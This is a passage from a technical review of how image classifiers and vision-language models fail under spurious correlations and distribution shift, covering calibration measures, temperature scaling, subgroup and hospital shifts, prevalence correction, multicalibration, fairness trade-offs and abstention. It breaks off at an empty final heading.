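For the last step, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected spurious feature and ten without it for each question. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that it is raining in a sunny scene. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature. With only ten images of each kind, some questions could pass by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the feature is present, it has an 11% chance of showing such a drop. If three such models make errors independently, the chance that at least one shows the drop is about 30%.

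The researchers then tested 15 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on the 124 original questions. The best score was 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The results list this score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the text attributes it to other models. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 68% and 85%.

The 124 questions are 0.2% of the original 55,911, and the researchers chose them because GPT-4o, a strong model, had got them wrong, so a score of 35.0% doesn't mean that these models fail on 65% of ordinary images. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 17.3%, as one would expect. Random guessing does better because it isn't biased toward the misleading answer. The filters may have removed many real cases, so the 0.2% isn't an estimate of how often spurious correlations cause errors. The best model, o4-mini, scored 50.5% on the generated images with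 the spurious feature, which don't come directly from GPT-4o's errors.

Instructing the models to identify possible spurious features before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 2 points. Some of this gain may also come from the selection, because the researchers chose questions that models had answered wrongly, and any change in the instructions can alter those answers.

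Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on original questions about the others. Over five random splits, with about 25 test questions each, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. After training on ordinary questions instead, accuracy was 34.4%, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain.

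The researchers suggest that the model learned a general ability to avoid shortcuts. It may also have learned that the most obvious answer is usually wrong, which was true of the questions in its training set. That would explain why its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Training on a mixture of both kinds gave 64.8% accuracy on the spurious questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones, which is a smaller drop on ordinary questions but also a smaller gain on spurious ones.

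## Calibration measured under shift

The results so far measure only whether each prediction is right. Most classifiers also give each label a probability, and the probability of the predicted label is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If accuracy drops at a new hospital and confidence drops equally, users at least get a warning. In most of the experiments below, confidence drops by much less than accuracy.

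### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N predictions into bins by confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 predictions.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
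|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 89% | 8 | 4.0 |

The ECE is 8.0 points. With a single bin it would be 6.0 points, the difference between the average confidence of 84.5% and the overall accuracy of 78.5%, because underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others. Merging bins can never raise ECE, so ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, however the predictions are binned.

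Small samples make ECE too high. Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, accuracy in a bin differs from confidence by chance, and the formula counts differences in either direction as error. For a bin with n_m predictions and a true accuracy of p, the expected gap is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/n_m). Suppose a two-label classifier is perfectly calibrated, its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and ECE uses 15 equal-width bins from 0% to 100%. Its measured ECE averages about 6 points on 180 images, the number of blond men in CelebA's test set, but 0.6 points on 20,000 images. A classifier can therefore look worse calibrated on a small group than on a large one when it isn't.

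Two other measures need no bins. With p_ik as the probability that the classifier gives label k for image i, and y_ik equal to 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, they are

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i(true label)

The Brier score and log loss are both best in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They also penalise uninformative predictions. A classifier that always gives 50% to each label in a balanced two-label task has an ECE of zero, but a Brier score of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69. Because both scores also depend on accuracy, a higher score under shift doesn't show on its own that calibration got worse.

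### Temperature scaling

A network computes a score, or logit, z_k for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before this conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images. If two labels' logits differ by 4, the confidence is 98.2% with T = 1 and 88.1% with T = 2. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

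The held-out images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a T that works well for them may be wrong elsewhere. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Later papers cite it for the finding that networks become miscalibrated when test images differ from the training data. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) cite it in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* and report that their own models, calibrated on familiar data, were usually still very miscalibrated on shifted data.

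### A comparison on eight realistic shifts

Many calibration studies tested only artificial corruptions, such as added noise or blur. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks with more realistic shifts. These included new subclasses in Living17, new hospitals in Camelyon17, chest X-rays from a different hospital system, mammograms from different scanners, and retinal images from other countries. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and some from large pretrained networks such as CLIP, and compared five training losses and ten ways of calibrating a model after training.

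Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift, whichever calibration method they used. A further experiment indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than the networks' larger size.

For a single network, the most reliable approach was temperature scaling with irrelevant images added to the held-out set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten held-out images, and gave each a target that assigned equal probability to every label. This improved calibration under shift even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures. More elaborate calibration methods had no significant advantage when they also used the textures.

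The added images probably help because they raise T, which lowers confidence on all images. This is useful when accuracy drops, but it can make the classifier underconfident on familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration under shift and calibration on familiar data on five of the eight datasets. A hospital whose images stay similar to the training data could therefore be worse off with this approach.

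Changing the training loss helped mainly when the classifier was not calibrated afterwards. The best option combined label smoothing, which trains towards slightly less certain targets (such as 97.5% instead of 100% in a two-label task), with entropy regularisation, which penalises confident predictions. Without later calibration, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on Living17 its ECE was half that of standard training. After calibration, none of the losses was consistently better than the standard one.

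Averaging the predictions of three networks also improved calibration under shift. It worked best when each network was calibrated without the textures before averaging. Averaging already lowers confidence when networks disagree. For example, if two networks each give 90% to a different label, each of those labels averages at most 50%. Adding textures may then lower confidence too far.

### Unfamiliar members of familiar categories

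Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested calibration on subtypes absent from training, such as new species within a familiar order of animals. They trained networks from scratch to predict broad categories. In their largest ImageNet task, the training images covered 383 subtypes in 25 categories, and the test included 3,872 other subtypes from the same categories. They also used Living17, Nonliving26 (a similar dataset of 26 object categories), and iNaturalist photographs from 25 orders. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on seen and unseen subtypes. The last column gives ECE on unseen subtypes after temperature scaling on images of seen ones.

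| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | ECE, unseen, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Living17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Nonliving26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 | 18.7 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 | 8.3 |

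On the 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 30.3 points but confidence fell by only about 11. On unseen subtypes, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 21.6 points. ECE can't be lower than that gap, so the choice of bins can't explain the high ECE. The Brier score and log loss also got worse, but this is weaker evidence of miscalibration because both normally get worse when accuracy falls.

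ECE rose by 5 to 28 points in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that Su and colleagues tested. The main figures come from single training runs, although a second run gave similar results. A vision transformer had the largest increase on the 25 ImageNet categories and on Living17. But it was less accurate than the ResNet-50 on seen subtypes, so this is weak evidence about transformers that start from large-scale pretraining.

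### Whether image corruption has the same effect

To test whether confidence stays this high whenever accuracy falls, Su and colleagues corrupted images of the seen subtypes in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. For each type of corruption, they estimated the severity that would reduce accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, then compared the drops in confidence. They excluded corruptions they couldn't match, leaving 14 types for the 25 ImageNet categories but only three for iNaturalist.

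| Dataset | Drop in confidence, corruption | Drop in confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 17.3 | 9.9 |

The networks' confidence therefore responded less to unseen subtypes than to corrupted images, but corruption also made the networks overconfident. Accuracy fell by an average of about 28.5 points across the four datasets, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 11 points with corruption and 19 with unseen subtypes.

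The difference may be much smaller for pretrained networks. On the 25 ImageNet categories, Su and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with fixed features from ordinary ImageNet pretraining. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen subtypes and 0.56 points on corrupted images. Pretraining also reduced the rise in ECE on unseen subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy fell nearly as much as it did without pretraining, so the improvement came mainly from a larger drop in confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues also found a benefit from pretraining, though Su and colleagues' result is a single comparison.

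### Why recalibration at home only partly helps

Temperature scaling on seen subtypes reduced ECE on those subtypes to between 1.4 and 2.2 points, but left it at 8.3 to 19.6 points on unseen ones. Vector scaling, which adjusts each category's logit separately, was worse than temperature scaling on unseen subtypes in three of the four datasets. On Living17, for example, it left an ECE of 25.3 points.

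The best temperature T was between 1.2 and 1.7 for seen subtypes and roughly 2 to 3 for unseen ones. When Su and colleagues fitted T directly to the unseen subtypes, ECE there fell to between 2 and 5 points, but ECE on seen subtypes rose to about 10. Fitting T this way also required the true labels of the unseen subtypes, which a developer wouldn't have.

Detecting unfamiliar subtypes and applying a higher temperature only to them didn't work well either. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes flagged only 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. A detector based on distance in the network's features did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that training on broad categories makes the network give similar features to different subtypes, including new ones.

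### Which categories become overconfident

Accuracy and calibration on unseen subtypes varied widely across the 25 ImageNet categories. Dogs had 117 subtypes in training, and the classifier was still 96.0% accurate on unseen ones, with an ECE of 2.2 points. Big cats had only three training subtypes. Their accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% on unseen ones, close to the 4% expected from guessing among 25 categories, and ECE rose to 80.6 points. In some of these errors, the classifier may have mistaken big cats for ordinary cats, which were a separate category. Overall, the classifier tended to be more overconfident on unseen subtypes in categories with fewer training subtypes (rank correlation −0.82).

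Categories with many subtypes may differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of training subtypes while keeping the number of images per category fixed.

| Training subtypes per category | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, unseen | Rise in ECE from seen to unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 35.9% | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 44.4% | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 45.8% | 25.8 | 22.6 |

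More varied training images reduced miscalibration, apparently because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If ECE is close to confidence minus accuracy here, as in the main results, average confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% with one training subtype to 72% with four. This suggests that a developer who can collect only a limited number of images should include many subtypes instead of many images of a few.

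### ECE at the fifth hospital

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the ECE of ImageNet-pretrained networks on the Camelyon17 test images, which all come from the fifth hospital. For three transformers after standard training, the table compares ECE on these images with ECE on the validation images, which Zhang and colleagues treat as familiar data.

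| Network | Accuracy, validation → fifth hospital | ECE, validation → fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 92.3% → 82.4% | 6.7 → 16.3 |
| Swin-Tiny | 94.2% → 82.7% | 4.7 → 16.0 |
| DeiT-Small | 88.1% → 80.5% | 10.7 → 18.3 |

ECE rose by almost exactly as much as accuracy fell. If the networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence must have stayed at about 99% on both sets. A pathologist looking only at the confidence then could not tell that the error rate had roughly doubled or tripled for two of the three networks.

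Zhang and colleagues also compared training methods on a DenseNet-121. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, while AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, and dual focal loss also uses the highest probability that the network assigns to a wrong label.

| Training method | Accuracy, fifth hospital | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
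|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Mixup | 88.3% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| AugMix | 71.0% | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| Focal loss | 87.1% | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Dual focal loss | 88.0% | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Temperature scaling halved the ECE of standard training here, and helped more than it did on most of the unseen-subtype datasets. AugMix did well on artificially corrupted photographs in the same paper, but here its calibration was worse than that of standard training. Good results on corrupted images therefore do not reliably predict good calibration at a new hospital.

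Their own method, Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification, removes fine detail from some of the training images, so that the network depends less on details that may change between hospitals. This can make it underconfident on familiar images. To prevent that, the method compares the usual gradient g with the gradient c of a calibration loss on unfiltered images. If g · c is negative, the planned step would make calibration worse, so the method replaces g with

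g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c

This removes the conflicting part of the step, so a small enough step doesn't increase calibration error on familiar images, to a first approximation.

Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.36 points for this method in their main comparison and 1.14 in a later one. Most of the improvement over standard training's 12.2 seems to come from dual focal loss, a part of the method that reached 2.7 by itself. Accuracy at this hospital varied by several points between training runs in the original Camelyon17 experiments, so small differences in ECE may not be meaningful. With ViT-Small, the method reduced ECE from 16.3 to 10.1 points, but accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.0%.

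### Calibration on minority groups

For datasets with a known spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy is enough to bound the gap between average confidence and accuracy on that group. In a two-label task, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 50%, so if accuracy on a group is A%, average confidence minus accuracy is between 50 − A and 100 − A points. A negative difference means underconfidence.

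| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Possible average overconfidence on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP's ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 7.9% | 42.1 to 92.1 points |
| Standard training, CelebA | 41.1% | 8.9 to 58.9 points |
| Best Group DRO result of Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | 88.9% | −38.9 to 11.1 points |

The first two classifiers must be overconfident on their worst group, with ECEs there of at least 42.1 and 8.9 points. Group DRO is more accurate, so it can be overconfident by much less, but it could still be badly underconfident on that group.

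A method can also raise worst-group accuracy while making the probabilities less accurate overall. Class balancing on CelebA multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7, so a classifier that accurately gave a portrait a 30% chance of being blond now gives it 71%. That would be correct if both classes were equally common, but it is far too high at the original proportions. Temperature scaling can't properly correct this, because it moves all probabilities closer to 50% or all of them further away. A developer who knows the class proportions in use can instead subtract ln 5.7, or about 1.74, from the log-odds of "blond".

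Yang and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy measures only the share of images in a group that the classifier gets right, and doesn't reflect calibration error, so they included ECE in SubpopBench. Equal error rates and equal calibration can conflict, as they did for the "no finding" label in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

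Kumar and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of standard training and robustness methods such as Group DRO. They calibrated one model of each kind on in-distribution data and averaged their probabilities. Without calibration, the more overconfident model would dominate the average. Across 11 natural shifts, the combination was more accurate than either model alone.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data |
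|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

These gains don't require good calibration on the shifted data, where both models were usually still very miscalibrated. But the theory predicts that the combination will be no more accurate than the robust model when a spurious correlation reverses, and experiments on three artificial shifts of this kind supported that prediction.

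The two-cue model shows why. On familiar images, the background is right 95% of the time and the bird's outline 90%, so a calibrated model that uses only the background is more confident than one that uses only the outline. For a waterbird on land with a clear outline, the background model gives "landbird" a probability of 95% and the outline model gives it 10%. Their average is 52.5%, so the combined model wrongly predicts "landbird". Calibration on familiar data gives the background model more influence because the background is the better cue there, but this weighting is wrong for the minority group.

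## What a calibration figure says about subgroups

Expected calibration error (ECE) is usually computed over a whole test set, so overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 predictions and gets 900 right. Its ECE is zero, even if it classifies 874 of 950 majority-group images correctly (92%) but only 26 of 50 minority-group images (52%).

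| Images | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 855 | 95% | −5 points |
| Minority | 100 | 45 | 45% | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

The pooled ECE is zero, yet the classifier is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the minority group. Finer bins wouldn't reveal this, because every prediction has the same confidence.

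Computing ECE separately for each group reveals miscalibration within groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the highest ECE of any subgroup. That would be 45 points here. But small samples inflate ECE, and taking the maximum across groups adds to the inflation. The evaluator also has to list the groups.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) instead learns subsets of similar cases from the outcomes, then compares recorded groups, such as women and men, within each subset. This helps show whether a gap between groups arises because one group has more of the cases that the model gets wrong for everyone, or because the model treats otherwise similar people differently.

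### Calibration holds only for a particular distribution

In the two-cue model from the theory section, the bird's outline is right 90% of the time and the background is right 95% of the time. The classifier that combines them by Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution. The table shows what happens to this classifier, and to one whose outline cue is right 97% of the time, when the background stops going with the label.

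| Outline cue | The two cues | Confidence | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, uninformative background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | Agree | 99.4% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 90% right | Disagree | 67.9% | 67.9% | 10% |
| 97% right | Agree | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 97% right | Disagree | 63.0% | 63.0% | 97% |

After the change, the cues agree on half the images. The first classifier then has a mean confidence of about 84% but an accuracy of 50%, so it is badly overconfident. The second has a mean confidence of about 81% but an accuracy of 97%, so it is underconfident.

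In this model, the sign of the error shows which cue dominates. The first classifier follows the background when the cues disagree, and the second follows the bird. The inference is weaker with real networks, because unfamiliar images can cause overconfidence even without a shortcut.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A change in how common a disease is has an exact correction if nothing else changes. Let π be the prevalence at the original hospital and π′ the prevalence at the new one. By Bayes' rule,

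new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a patient a 50% chance of illness at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. At a hospital where 2% are ill, the odds fall from 1 to (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90) = 0.18, a probability of about 16%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested such corrections on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers trained a network for each task, then made the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest in the test data. Temperature scaling alone left the networks miscalibrated. Calibration error stayed close to zero when they also added a constant to each class's score and weighted the held-out images by the expected prevalence. This recalibration reduced the average penalty assigned to the networks' decisions by 25%, and small errors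 in the estimated prevalence did little harm.

These experiments support the formula but don't test its main assumption, that ill patients' images look the same at both hospitals and so do healthy patients' images. Godau and colleagues created each change by resampling a single dataset, so the assumption held automatically. The assumption is plausible when the disease causes what is visible in the image and the hospitals differ only in how many of their patients have it.

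Adjusting predictions for a new hospital's disease rate fails if the hospital has a different scanner or sees the disease at an earlier stage, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls conditional shift. For example, the adjustment might lower a 50% prediction to 16%. If the sign behind that prediction is only a third as common as before among ill patients, but just as common as before among healthy ones, the correct probability is about 6%.

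Patient groups often differ in more than prevalence. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for subgroups automatically and found that prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% across them, while the share of ill patients that the classifier detected ranged from 10% to 98%. If only prevalence differed, this share would be the same in every subgroup apart from sampling error.

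### Adapting to a new mix of labels and attributes

A hospital may not know how prevalent a disease is among its patients. Software can estimate the prevalence from unlabelled images by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM corrects the classifier's predictions for an assumed prevalence, replaces that prevalence with the average corrected prediction, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM with well-calibrated predictions performed best in earlier comparisons, but that its own method did better on two simple image datasets.

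Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extended this idea to spurious correlations by treating each combination of label y and attribute z as one class. They assume that images within each combination look the same everywhere and only the proportions change. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict y and z together, with a correction for group size, and calibrate it.
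2. Use EM on unlabelled images from the new setting to estimate how common each combination is there.
3. Multiply each predicted probability by the combination's new share divided by its training share, rescale the results to sum to one, and add up the combinations with the same label.

In the two-cue model, the adapted classifier would ignore an uninformative background. If the background matched the bird only 10% of the time, the background's weight would be −2.20 instead of 2.94, so a land background would count as evidence for a waterbird. The method can therefore use a reversed correlation, whereas an invariant classifier ignores the background.

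Sun and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays from CheXpert. They trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which the condition was strongly correlated with sex, then tested it on 21 mixtures in which the correlation ranged from strong in one direction to strong in the other. The adapted classifier had a higher AUC than the invariant ones, except where the condition and sex were nearly independent and sex gave no useful information.

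On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 95.2% with adaptation and 93.2% with standard training. On CelebA, where the group proportions hardly change between training and test, it was 95.6% with adaptation and 95.9% with standard training. Adaptation is designed to maximize average accuracy in the new setting, so it may still do poorly on a group that remains rare there. Sun and colleagues targeted worst-group accuracy with a version that assumes all groups are equally common, which reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 84.7% on CelebA. Both versions need attribute labels for training, and neither is likely to help with a scanner that changes the images themselves.

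### Calibration within groups

A classifier is calibrated within groups if a score of s means a probability of s in every group:

P(y = 1 | score = s, group = a) = s

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, a stronger condition that requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection. The groups may overlap. For example, the collection could contain every sufficiently large group defined by a combination of four recorded characteristics.

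The multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the average prediction is too high or too low, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no large error remains. In the example with 1,000 images, it would change the confidence to 95% for the majority and 45% for the minority, which would reduce the mean squared error of the confidence from 0.090 to 0.0675. Multicalibration therefore doesn't have to make predictions less accurate, at least by this measure.

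The correction works only if the classifier can tell the groups apart, from the image or from the patient's record. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise patient groups in 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute. Their AUCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. When groups are hard to recognise, a model that sees only the image has to give similar-looking patients the same probability, even if their risks differ by group. Removing demographic information can create the same problem.

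Calibration within groups also doesn't guarantee good worst-group accuracy. On its training data, the first two-cue classifier is calibrated both for birds on land and for birds on water, yet it misclassifies every bird with a mismatched background, with an average confidence of 71%. The group "waterbirds on land" is defined partly by the label, so a classifier is calibrated within it only if it assigns every bird there a 100% probability of being a waterbird.

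Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration against this kind of objection with a weather example. A forecast gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on 8 of 10 days in the first and 2 of 10 in the second. The forecast is too pessimistic for the first city's sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. This defence is reasonable when the outcome is truly unpredictable, but it is much weaker for Waterbirds, where the bird is visible in the image and a better classifier could recognise it.

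Multicalibration is little used in industry, according to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes this to the need to specify groups by hand, poor scalability and the risk of making other measures worse, and proposes a method meant to avoid all three. The resources required also grow quickly with the number of labels, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) considers full multicalibration infeasible in practice for more than a few labels. Setting data aside for a separate correction step may not be the best use of limited data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes gave better multicalibration than such a step.

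### Calibration across several hospitals

When the groups are hospitals, miscalibration within them may mean that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% chance of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be relying on something whose link to illness varies between hospitals.

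In the two-cue model, suppose the background matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. When the cues disagree, the background is right 67.9% of the time in the first environment but only 30.8% in the second, so no single probability is correct in both. A classifier that uses only the bird's outline can report 90% confidence in both environments and be calibrated. A classifier that always reports 50% is also calibrated in both, so calibration is useful only together with a requirement for accuracy.

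Wald and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers and normally distributed features. A classifier gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if it is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features and the environments differ in a sufficiently general way. Three hospitals would be enough for only one spurious feature, and the proof assumes unlimited data from each environment.

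The theorem also assumes that the label is equally common everywhere, which is rarely true of hospitals. In the earlier example of two pooled hospitals with very different prevalences, patients with the same signs had a 17% chance of being ill at one hospital and a 99% chance at the other. A classifier has to recognise the hospital to be calibrated at both. Requiring calibration at every training hospital can therefore lead a classifier to use the hospital's identity, which is the shortcut the requirement is supposed to rule out.

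Wald and colleagues tested three ways of improving calibration on Camelyon17. The first adjusted a trained network's scores using images pooled from the training hospitals. The second adjusted the scores to reduce the error at the worst of those hospitals. The third fine-tuned the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital. The table shows accuracy at the unseen hospital, with the standard deviation over four runs in brackets.

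| Original training | No adjustment | Pooled adjustment | Worst-hospital adjustment | Fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.7% (14.4) | 71.2% (8.9) | 71.2% (8.6) | 75.8% (4.9) |
| CORAL | 72.4% (4.4) | 76.0% (5.4) | 76.8% (6.5) | 80.0% (3.9) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.9% (6.8) | 73.3% (6.6) | 73.4% (6.9) | 74.0% (6.1) |

Fine-tuning had the highest accuracy in every row, but four runs are few for such a variable dataset. The gains from the first two adjustments are also weak evidence for the theory, because both keep the order of the scores and so raise accuracy mainly by moving the cut-off between "tumour" and "normal". Adjusting for the worst hospital was hardly better than ordinary pooled calibration.

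### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A classifier can be calibrated in two patient groups and still miss more ill patients in one of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that if a classifier is calibrated within each group, the average score for ill patients, healthy patients or both must differ between the groups, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence.

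The proof is short. Let π be a group's prevalence, m₁ the average score of ill patients and m₀ the average score of healthy ones. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its prevalence, so

π = π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀

which rearranges to

π(1 − m₁) = (1 − π) m₀

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups but π differs, both equations can hold only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate versions of the three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence.

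Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict for yes-or-no predictions. Her example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its scores were approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often. She relates the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the precision and the prevalence π by

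FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

If a classifier finds 80% of ill patients with 80% precision in two groups, one with a prevalence of 10% and the other 30%, its false positive rate is 2.2% in the first and 8.6% in the second. Calibrated scores in both groups don't guarantee equal precision, though, because one group can have more scores far above the classification threshold.

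This conflict affects methods that raise worst-group accuracy. When groups combine a label with an attribute, equal accuracy across them means equal error rates for each attribute value. A spurious correlation means the label's prevalence differs between attribute values. In the Waterbirds training set, 1.6% of birds on land are waterbirds, compared with 85.2% of birds on water. If a classifier is calibrated on both backgrounds at these proportions, its average score for waterbirds, landbirds or both must differ between backgrounds, unless it recognises the birds perfectly.

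*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) suggests partly avoiding the conflict by keeping the scores calibrated and equalising error rates only in the decisions made from them. One way to do this is to use a different threshold for each group, but two patients with the same risk may then get different decisions.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Hospitals could let a classifier decide only when it is confident and refer the other images to a doctor. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this kind of abstention with standardly trained classifiers on five image and text datasets. As the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy on the remaining predictions rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy rose less or fell.

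On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose. On Waterbirds and a version of CheXpert, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The CheXpert task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious attribute was a chest tube or other device. On a language task, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the questions, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

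To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted label, so it is zero when the classifier is undecided. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, removing these predictions raises accuracy on the rest if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

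Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Group | Accuracy without abstaining | Share still answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 74% | 99.5% |
| Minority | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the groups grows from 55 to about 68 points. The classifier also refers two thirds of the minority to a doctor. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention affects groups unequally, because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. Referral may protect those patients if doctors are accurate and available, but it may also make them wait longer.

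Group DRO largely prevented the gap from growing in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. It made margins more similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the classifier abstained more. But group DRO needs group labels in training, so abstaining on low-confidence predictions does not replace finding out which groups a classifier fails on.

### Which criterion should govern clinical use

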